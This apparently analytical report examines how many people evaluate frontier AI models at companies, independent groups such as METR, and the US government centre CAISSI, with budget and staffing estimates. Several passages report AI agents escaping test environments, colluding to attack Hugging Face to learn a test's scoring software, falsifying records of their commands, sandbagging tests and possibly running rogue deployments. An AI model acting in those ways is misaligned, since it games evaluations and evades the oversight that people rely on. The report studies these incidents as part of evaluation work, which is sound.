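Staffing figures also reveal a company's strategy. Epoch AI found 21 open roles related to custom chips on OpenAI's careers page and none on Anthropic's, and could infer that OpenAI, but not Anthropic, was trying to design its own chips. A company that published how many people test its models' abilities in biology, hacking and autonomy would give competitors similar clues and a fair idea of which teams to recruit from.

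A more innocent explanation is that a company may not have a good number to publish. Anthropic would have to decide whether to count alignment researchers who run tests for part of the week, engineers who maintain the software, and contractors. It could give a number for the Frontier Red Team because that is a named team with a public role. This is probably also why the best available headcount is for a team whose duties include publicity, which is a reason not to assume that 15 is typical.

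### What company evaluators can see

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, thinks outsiders cannot get the most important evidence. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he calls the frontier "invisible to everyone outside the companies" and warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

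A company can use a new model internally for some time before releasing it, and during that time its employees may be the only people able to test it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models as well as released ones. Outsiders can read the published version, but the company redacts some of it, and reading it doesn't let them test the unreleased models.

In the same report, Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its models are severely misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Part of its argument rests on the training processes it used, and an evaluator who can only send prompts to the finished model cannot check that part. A company evaluator may be able to read the training records, ask the people who ran the training, examine the model's internal activity or train a copy further to see what else it can do. These are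 powerful methods of elicitation, and they also help catch a model that deliberately fails a test.

Companies also hold enormous records of what their models have done. After some of its models got out of test environments and onto the open internet, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company found four cybersecurity evaluations in which this had happened, all built by the same outside partner. Events this rare would be nearly impossible to find in the few thousand runs an independent evaluator might have, and even the partner presumably couldn't have searched the rest of Anthropic's records.

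Evaluations can also require a lot of computing power. A single attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack can use 100 million tokens, and rare successes show up only after many attempts. A company runs its own models at cost and can decide to spend more when a result is doubtful. But its evaluators compete for computing power with colleagues who want it for training or for customers, so they may not get as much as they want.

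Company evaluators lack some of the knowledge they need, though, such as the sensitive information about nuclear weapons that governments hold. Goldman describes how Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to find out whether its models could reveal such information. The models could not. Anthropic's researchers could hardly have established this alone, since they would have had trouble recognising secret information that they weren't allowed to see.

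Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company. They would get access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If this works, it would weaken the case that only employees can evaluate frontier systems properly. The plan would also take evaluators from organisations that have few to spare.

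### Testing an employer's own model

One worry about company evaluators is that their employer wants to release the model. Benton thinks competition pushes all frontier companies to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. Benton doesn't accuse former colleagues of complacency, and describes many of them as terrified by the systems they are building. But evaluators report to managers who have to weigh the results against a competitor's launch date.

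Money may affect the evaluators more directly. LawAI notes that many AI experts hold stock options or other equity, which would also create problems under conflict-of-interest rules if they went to work for the government. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so a test result that delayed an important model could reduce the value of its evaluators' savings. Salaried employees at nonprofits don't usually have this financial interest, though they can have other biases.

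The best evidence in favour of internal testing is that it has sometimes led to costly decisions. In 2025 the Frontier Red Team's results led Anthropic to apply stricter rules to the release of Claude Opus 4 than to any of its earlier models. The company strengthened its protection against theft of the weights and blocked answers that might help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon. It called this "precautionary and provisional", so the team did not have to prove the model was dangerous before the company acted. Companies also have selfish reasons to want accurate results, since a model that helped a terrorist would badly hurt their business.

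But the decision also had benefits. Wendy Anderson, a former US Defense Department official, told Goldman that companies which put safety at the centre of their strategy gain credibility with regulators and help shape the rules. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, pointed out that a team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. When Goldman wrote, Anthropic's red team belonged to the policy division, while the equivalent teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat closer to technical research and security. A policy division can use striking findings about how powerful the company's models are. Internal evaluators can therefore face pressure to play down a danger that would delay a release or to play up an ability that would impress Washington.

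Evaluation also overlaps with product development. In a biography for Congress, Graham (2025) describes the job of leading the red team as "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities of AI models". Finding out what a model can do often means building better tools for it, and the same tools can make the model more useful to customers. An outsider would find it hard to tell how much of the team's time goes to measuring risk.

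Secrecy makes all this difficult to check. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who oversaw the team, told Goldman that some of its tests were impossible to game because the company had never published them. Keeping the questions private stops them from leaking into training data, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether they are good questions. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, thought the real test would be whether Anthropic put its business interests second when its own policy team raised legitimate national security concerns. He added that this would depend on who was in charge at the time.

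### Moves in and out of the companies

People move between companies, nonprofits and government often enough that any breakdown of staff by sector soon goes out of date. Anthropic began in 2021 with seven people who had left OpenAI, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. The Anthropic Institute's first hires included Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Zoe Hitzig, formerly of OpenAI, though neither necessarily works on evaluation. Moves like these shift expertise between companies without adding to the supply outside them.

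Benton's move to METR does add to it. So does the departure of Steven Adler, who used to research safety at OpenAI and later helped to start Guidelight AI Standards, a group that draws up safety benchmarks for the industry. Such departures affect the organisations people join much more than the companies they leave. Suppose the companies had 300 safety staff and ten evaluators left for METR. The companies would lose 3% of their safety staff, and their share of the field would fall from 37% to 36%. METR, which has 31 FTEs in McAleese's table, would grow by almost a third.

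Former employees of a frontier AI company know how it runs its tests and which questions to ask, which may be very useful to an independent evaluator, but they can no longer open its training records or try its next model. That knowledge also goes out of date quickly when models change every few months. Some former employees stop testing models, or never tested them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters two months later.

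Some of the companies' staff also came from government. Graham spent two years advising the British prime minister on science and technology before helping to found the Frontier Red Team in 2022. Keane Lucas, who presented the team's hacking results at the DEF CON security conference in 2025, is a former US Air Force captain. Collin Burns moved into government, but spent only four days as director of the US government's testing centre.

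## Independent evaluators and the demand for outside auditors

Independent evaluators test frontier models from outside both the companies and government. The best documented is METR, the nonprofit that Joe Benton left Anthropic to join. METR can raise money faster than it can find staff, which is unusual for a nonprofit. On 3 December 2026, six large AI companies agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Organisations like METR could supply some of those auditors, but they are small.

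### METR's staff and money

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR and runs it from Berkeley, California. Business Insider visited in July 2026. According to a Chinese account of its article, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR has 35 staff and advertises salaries of up to $503,000, far above what US federal pay scales allow. Barnes said the field was limited mainly by people, not money, and wanted a team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, would be happy to see the field's workforce grow tenfold and said the shortage already restricts what the team can study.

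METR's fundraising supports Barnes's point about money. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Paying all 35 people $503,000 each would cost $17.6 million a year, so the commitments would cover four years of those salaries. But the money also has to pay for computing, offices and security, and donors may spread it over several years.

The 35 includes people who don't test models. In late November METR's staff page named 27 technical staff and six people in operations, besides its leadership and policy teams, so the total had probably risen a little since the summer. The 27 is only a rough count of METR's share of the narrow pool, because some technical staff mainly build software and some managers do evaluation work. Barnes, for example, isn't one of the 27 but is one of eleven contributors to the November report *AI R&D-relevant model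 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

McAleese counted 31 FTEs at METR in 2025. Growth from 31 to 35 would be 13%, which is slow for an organisation with this much money, though the two figures come from different methods. METR also loses people, such as the researcher Lawrence Chan, and some of its recruits come from organisations that were already independent. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, was at the nonprofit Redwood Research in August and on METR's technical staff list by November. His move did not add an evaluator to the independent sector, unlike Benton's move from Anthropic.

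### What METR hires for

METR's *Careers* page describes a hiring process with a coding screen, take-home work tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office. METR pays candidates for the tests and trials. METR's March 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, says the work tests count most.

This is probably a better way of finding evaluators than reading CVs, and it gives a chance to people whom nobody at METR knows. But it takes time from existing evaluators, who have to design and mark the tests and supervise the trials. If METR invited 30 finalists to fill ten jobs, the trials alone would take 60 days.

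The research job pays $250,000 to $450,000 and requires someone who reliably notices "important but subtle methodological limitations" and can turn a confused question into a useful result. METR needed this skill when its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol conflicted, because someone had to recognize that none of them could be trusted.

METR also needs people to run evaluations. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* role pays $286,000 to $503,000. METR looks first for a strong software engineer who works fast, can debug an unfamiliar system from its logs and will spot errors in transcripts, and it lists research taste as only "nice to have". There are many good software engineers, so a shortage in this role would be harder to attribute to a lack of skilled people.

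METR's trouble hiring could mean that few people can do the work, that its standards are very high, or that suitable people prefer to work for AI companies. Knowing how many people apply, how many pass the tests and how many of those turn down an offer would help distinguish these explanations. Without those numbers, the evidence is indirect.

There is fairly good evidence that outside evaluators compete with AI companies for staff. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that METR's pay is close to the companies' but doesn't include stock, according to 金融界. Painter also thought that more company employees might join if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If Painter is right, qualified people exist but work elsewhere.

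Security engineers can earn even more than $503,000 at METR, which advertises its *Platform Engineer, Application Security* job at $328,000 to $579,000. An evaluator with access to unreleased models is an obvious target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

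METR's referral bonus is weak evidence that the pool of qualified candidates is small. In December 2025, METR was offering $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate for its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* post. An employer with plenty of good applicants wouldn't need to do this, but referral bonuses are common in the technology industry. Parikh's wish for a field ten times the size is stronger evidence, because Parikh works alongside the people METR hires.

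METR is selective, but not about credentials, since it encourages people with unusual backgrounds to apply. It also wants technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, which rules out many people who could do the job from London or Boston.

Competition and the high bar probably explain more of the difficulty than a lack of capable people. If so, better pay or a legal role for auditors could draw people out of the companies fairly soon, which would increase the number of independent evaluators without adding many to the total.

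### The rest of the independent sector

McAleese's 2025 table is still the most convenient source for the size of the other organisations. It lists 104 technical FTEs at METR, Apollo Research, FAR, Transluce, Redwood Research, Palisade Research, Epoch AI and Gray Swan AI, some of whom do no testing. Replacing METR's 31 with the later figure of 35 gives 108. Counting only METR's 27 named technical staff and Apollo Research's 19 gives 46. The table leaves out commercial testers such as Irregular, which might add several dozen people. A reasonable guess for the independent sector is therefore 50 to 150 evaluators. Most of the uncertainty comes from the commercial firms and from how much time the research groups spend on testing.

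Governments already use some of this capacity. METR works with UK AISI and has a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, so anyone adding up government and independent capacity could easily count the same people twice. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes Barnes as saying that METR was struggling to run all the evaluations and assessments that companies and governments were asking for, build new tests, and read the safety claims that developers publish.

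### Six companies and a deadline

The new demand for outside auditors comes from the White House Accord, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for the accord's promises. According to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December, and to hire an external auditor to do the same. The accord is voluntary and has no penalty for missing the deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that also calls it nonbinding.

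According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies' dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The companies are therefore due to choose their auditors before settling some of the standards that the auditors might check.

Twenty-eight days is also too short to train anyone, and barely long enough for an evaluator to recruit, given METR's tests and trials and the notice most new staff have to give their previous employer. The companies will have to use people who already do this work or similar work.

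The number of people needed for outside audits depends on what an audit involves. An audit of procedures would check whether the company ran the tests it promised, kept proper records and told its board the results. Large accounting firms have many people trained to do that, and could probably learn the rest quickly. An audit that tested the models would need people who can elicit a model's abilities and recognise when it is cheating or deliberately underperforming. Accounting firms would have to hire those people from the same small pool as everyone else. "Monitoring the safety of models" sounds more like testing, but a company could read it as either kind of audit.

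The table below shows what the second kind would require. The team sizes are illustrative. The last two columns compare the total with METR's 27 technical staff and the 108 people at the eight organisations above.

| Evaluators per company | Total for six companies | Share of METR's technical staff | Share of the eight organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 44% | 11% |
| 5 | 30 | 111% | 28% |
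| 10 | 60 | 222% | 56% |

Five per company is a reasonable number. METR spent about three months of 2026 on an industry-wide risk assessment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the assessment gave METR access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing. That work produced one report on four companies, and an auditor who had to monitor every important model at all six would have to do it continuously.

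METR is an obvious candidate, and describes itself in a job advertisement as the "canonical third party assessor". But the accord calls for companies to hire an auditor, and METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models. It would have to change that policy or do the audits at its donors' expense. METR also admits in the same advertisement that it doesn't yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would require. Commercial testers such as Irregular can charge for audits, though a firm that depends on a few AI companies for its income may find it hard to report unfavorable findings to them.

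Who counts as independent is also disputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the outside evaluators the company plans to embed would be like the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and named METR as a possible example. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

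The objection about authority has some merit, since a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. METR's funding and conflict-of-interest policy give it some protection, but not a right to stay. The objection about social ties is harder to act on than Gyges' comparison with accountancy suggests. Accountancy is a large profession, so a firm can usually replace a conflicted auditor. If a similar rule excluded half of the 108 people above, the remaining 54 would be too few to staff a team of ten at each company. A strict rule would also be likely to exclude the people who know best how the companies train and test their models, because many of them learned it there.

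### Days instead of weeks

Outside evaluators often have very little time with a model. Some told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that companies were giving them much less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often have to share one rate-limited connection to the model with other testers.

An evaluation needs more people when there is less time to do it. If one takes 60 person-days of skilled work, four people can finish it in three working weeks. If the company allows only three days, it takes 20 people, or about three quarters of METR's technical staff. Even that assumes the work divides perfectly, which it won't, because somebody has to see the first results before deciding what to test next. Evaluators who can't find the extra people have to do less testing.

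Extra people may not help at all if they share a connection. Ten attempts at a test as demanding as UK AISI's simulated network attack can use a billion tokens. At a hypothetical million tokens a minute, one tester working alone would need about 17 hours. If four testers each ran their own ten attempts and shared the connection equally, each would need about 67 hours, so a single test would take up nearly all of a three-day window.

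The tests are getting expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. Canal's team would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company suggested to Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save money but would not be a controlled test.

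Chan, the former METR researcher, attributes most of these problems to testing being voluntary. Evaluators depend on companies for access and so "have to stay on their good side". A tester who complains about a three-day testing window may not get access to the next model. An auditor might do better with a contract that guarantees enough time and access, but the company writing the contract has a strong incentive to keep the terms loose.

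Some evaluators think the weeks before release are the wrong time to test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a clever model with bad aims would already do harm during training or in the company's own tests. Barnes argued in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours that as soon as a model exists, someone can steal it and the company's staff can misuse it, while a company can usually withdraw a released model unless it has published the weights. Barnes would rather have evaluators assess the existing models before a company starts training the next one, and then check progress during training.

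The Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform during a test, supports both of them. Their proposal would also need far more staff. Testing before release comes in bursts, so a small team can move from one company to the next, but following a model through training means keeping people at every company all year.

### What one investigation took

METR's inquiry into that break-in shows unusually clearly how much labour such work takes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had planned to spend two days there, from 29 to 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to clarify how it had compiled the data and to give them a fuller set. They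 published on 26 August, four weeks after they started.

They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. Even at an optimistic one hour per transcript, three people working full time would need eleven weeks to read them all. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI supplied free. Three people at METR's top research salary would cost about $104,000 over the four weeks, so the computing was probably worth more than three times as much as the labour.

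Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's scoring software worked. The investigators also made mistakes, such as first taking the name "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. An auditor who had left after the planned two days might never have found this out.

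The scope was also narrow, leaving out earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. A full investigation would also establish whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months. If METR put all 27 of its technical staff into teams of three, it could run nine investigations at once but would have nobody left to test new models.

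### How far AI can stretch a small staff

That example supports the case for automation, since the three investigators could not have covered the material in a month without AI agents. Software already runs and marks most tests, and models now help people write code and analyse data. If each evaluator can do several times as much as before, a count of 50 or 150 people understates what the sector can do.

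*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot study, gives a rough estimate of the effect. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same program, which trains an AI model further, run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The total benefit of AI on this task is presumably larger, because the study compared the newer model with an older one rather than with working unaided.

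But evaluators don't spend all their time on tasks like this, and the rest of the job limits the gain. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This is called Amdahl's law. The table applies it to METR's 27 technical staff and shows how many people working at the old speed it would take to match their output.

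| Share of work that AI speeds up | At 1.8 times the speed | At 10 times | If that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 49 | 54 |
| 80% | 42 | 96 | 135 |
| 100% | 49 | 270 | No limit |

If half the job needs human judgement, even infinitely fast AI can only double a team's output. The size of that share therefore matters more than further improvements in the parts AI already does well.

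METR tested models on the other part by asking them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success. This is simple when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but hard when nobody can quickly tell whether an idea was good. The program in the pilot is easy to check because anyone can time it.

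That result is the best evidence here that judgement is the scarce part, though it doesn't show how scarce. METR's researchers would presumably reject many proposals from people as well, and for a fair comparison they would have to score both kinds without knowing which was which. Models are also improving quickly, as Kinniment and colleagues make plain in the title of their report, so today's division of labour could change within a year.

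Better models also make more work for evaluators. METR says models are nearly too good for its time-horizon test to measure, and it expects to be running a replacement over the following 6 to 18 months. Chan told Axios that models have also become more likely to cheat and better at noticing when they are being tested. In the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to make it look as though they had run a different command. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An AI assistant that relied on those records would pass the deception on to the evaluator, so someone has to decide when to distrust the records and the assistant.

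Some evidence is ambiguous even to experts with excellent access. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Other evaluators therefore can't use the published version to check METR's reasoning or build on it. An auditor who doubted the conclusions would need the same access and would have to repeat much of the work.

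## The US government's evaluation centre and other federal teams

The US government's best-known evaluators work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. The latest name reflects President Trump's preference for calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI.

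According to LawAI, the centre had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025. McAleese's table for the same year lists 10 FTEs, so his count may have missed half of them. Nobody appears to have published a later headcount, but Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes UK AISI's staff as more than three times as large.

### Six teams and no vacancies

CAISSI has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams:

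- Cyber tests how well models can find and exploit software flaws.
- Chem/Bio tests chemical and biological abilities, including the design of molecules.
- Frontier Assessment tests general ability, works with AI companies before they release models, and builds the software for running large evaluations at short notice.
- Agent Security attacks AI agents to see whether an outsider could hijack them.
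- Applied Systems studies how people use AI in real work and checks whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.
- Partnerships manages agreements with companies and universities and writes guidelines.

The centre has a little over 20 people, or fewer than four per team, even counting its leadership. Excluding Partnerships and a few managers, CAISI probably accounts for 15 to 20 people in the narrow pool. Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But with teams this small, two departures could halve a team's staff.

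The centre's workload has also grown. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*). Outside organisations do some of the work. In slides from March, NIST (2026) lists METR, RAND, Scale AI and SecureBio among the partners that give the centre access to private benchmarks or data. These partners' staff add to what CAISI can do, but they are already included in counts of the independent sector.

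Every CAISI employee must be a US citizen. LawAI notes that most people in the United States with PhD-level AI expertise were born abroad. Some of them have become citizens, but the rule excludes a large share of the people who could do the job.

In late 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to apply for federal jobs, guest research posts and other arrangements. Around the start of 2026, NIST advertised for an AI research scientist. By 30 September 2026, the centre's careers page listed all six teams as not hiring. People could still join only through a research associateship with the Applied Systems team, which takes applications in February and August. Hiring may have stopped earlier, since NIST could have updated the page mainly to replace "AI" with "SI".

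### Cuts at NIST and changes at the top

In February 2025, Fortune (2025) covered reports that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. NIST eventually lost more, largely through resignations and similar departures. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) puts the loss at over 700 positions by early 2026, about a fifth of the original total. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of the institute's other AI work, lost about 89 people and had 289 left.

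NIST seems to have protected its AI work from the worst of the staff reductions. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows AI positions rising from 81 in 2025 to 93 in 2026, while total positions in NIST's laboratory programmes fell from 2,675 to 2,450. The 93 positions amount to 82 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Subtracting CAISI's staff leaves about 60 FTEs elsewhere in NIST, working on tasks such as detecting deepfakes or drafting technical standards. Some of them might belong in the wide pool, but few test models for dangerous abilities.

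The centre's leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. MeriTalk notes that his successor, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would become the centre's acting director. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

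Losing a director reduces the headcount by only one, but it can affect hiring for months. Candidates considering a large pay cut to work in government will want to know who would be in charge and whether the centre would keep its current role. Burns's removal could especially discourage people at Anthropic, who are among the few with recent experience of testing frontier models.

The White House may now take some of the remaining senior staff. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the news website The Information reported on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later the Associated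 Press described a looser arrangement, in which the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026).

Three people would be about one in seven of the centre's staff, if it still has slightly over 20. They would remain in the federal government, so a national count wouldn't change, but they might spend their time briefing officials instead of supervising tests. The White House offices have little capacity to replace that supervision. The Office of Science and Technology Policy has an estimated 33 full-time-equivalent staff for 2026 (House Science Committee, 2026), and its work is mainly policy.

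Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could lead officials to alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought it might bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since working closer to the president might expose evaluators to more pressure while also giving them more influence. Transformer reports that Fall's office tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government blocked it, but that the test seems to have had little influence on the decision.

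### What the centre still publishes

Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Congress started asking about the missing reports in August. In November, the Associated Press reported more broadly that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

The centre's news page doesn't support the broader claim. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and an entry on GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August. It also lists two guidance documents under the centre's new name. One covers preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, and the other is a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do a task, with comments due by February 2027.

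So CAISI has published research since June, and at least one item, on a specific model, must have appeared two months or more after the reported halt. Either the administration has partly lifted the restriction, or the restriction was narrower than the press reports suggest. Both models named in these entries are Chinese. A rule against publishing assessments of American models would fit the evidence well, though none of these sources describes one.

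A lack of published reports is poor evidence that the evaluators have left or stopped work. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as before. But the lack of reports makes the centre's capacity harder to judge from outside, because readers can no longer compare the number and quality of its reports with the size of its staff.

NIST had planned to use published reports as its measure of success. In its 2027 budget submission, it promised eight reports on frontier models that year if Congress gave the centre the extra money it wanted, and four otherwise. The extra money would pay for 25 more FTEs in the first year, which works out to about six for each additional report, though the new staff would also build tests, brief other agencies and do work that NIST can't publish.

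### How many people the budget can pay for

CAISI's budget gives a rough idea of its size, since there is no recent headcount. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre, out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Counting half of that loan, its 2026 total is up to about $15 million.

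The 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September, the day NIST updated the careers page. If nothing replaced the loan, the centre lost a third of its funding that day. This may help explain why none of the teams was hiring, although the lack of a permanent director could also be a reason.

For 2027, NIST asked for $27 million for CAISI, $16 million more than the existing $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million. The difference is probably a $947,000 inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work, which the slides seem to add to CAISI's share.

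The request is useful here because it includes a price for each new employee. NIST wanted to create 34 posts. It expected hiring to take time, so it assumed that the posts would be empty for a quarter of the first year on average, and counted them as 25 FTEs. With all 34 people working the whole year, the extra pay and benefits would raise the cost from $16.05 million to about $17.7 million. That is $522,000 a post, including computing, equipment and outside contracts. The number of people a budget can support is then

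people = annual budget / $522,000

| Annual budget | Source of the figure | People it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 19 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 29 |
| $20 million | Limit on a House bill in mid-2026 (Transformer) | 38 |
| $27 million | NIST's request for 2027 | 52 |

LawAI's figure of slightly over 20 staff falls between the first two rows. The centre already had the loan when LawAI counted, so the formula may overestimate its staff by about a quarter, perhaps because the centre spent much of the loan on software and computing. The formula is still accurate enough to rule out CAISI having grown to 60 or 100 people on its own budget in 2026. However, more people could work in its offices than are on its payroll, because it may also host guest researchers and staff seconded from other agencies.

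Only some of the 34 new employees would be evaluators. Five would be "AI evaluations scientists" and two would be specialists in offensive hacking. Another eleven would be AI research scientists, research engineers or "members of technical staff", who could also do evaluations. The rest include three administrative staff, a standards architect, and several computer and data scientists. None of the job titles refers to biology, although the centre has a biology team to staff.

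Pay could also make the posts hard to fill. NIST budgeted $143,913 or $169,279 for each member of technical staff, depending on grade. METR's research job with the same title starts at $250,000, and METR still can't find enough people.

### The Institute for Progress costing

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated the annual cost of two versions of the centre. A "limited" centre, at $26 million, would run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write baseline standards. An "equipped" centre, at $84 million, could carry out all of the centre's tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan.

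IFP first estimated the cost of each technical employee. It assumed a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal pay scale, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs, giving about $350,000 per full-time equivalent. It then grouped the equipped centre's work under four headings. IFP's written account doesn't state a staff total, but if the amounts for these headings cover only personnel, dividing their sum by $350,000 gives one.

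| Task | Annual cost | FTEs at $350,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 149 |

The rows add up to 148 because of rounding. About 109 of the FTEs fall under the two headings that involve building or running tests, though some of those people would write standards or study foreign AI projects instead. The equipped centre could therefore need close to 100 evaluators, about as many people as work at the eight best-known independent organisations combined.

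The $52 million leaves out another $32 million that IFP needs to reach its total. Part of this pays for managers and support staff, at one for every six to ten technical employees, or 15 to 25 people. IFP then adds 10% for overhead. On top of that it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Applied in that order, these rules give

low estimate = $52 million × (1 + 1/10) × 1.10 × 1.18 = $74 million

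high estimate = $52 million × (1 + 1/6) × 1.10 × 1.18 = $79 million

Both fall $5 million to $10 million short of $84 million. IFP describes its total as "up to" $84 million, so it may have assumed more support staff or higher pay for senior researchers. The gap is small enough that roughly 150 technical staff is still a reasonable estimate.

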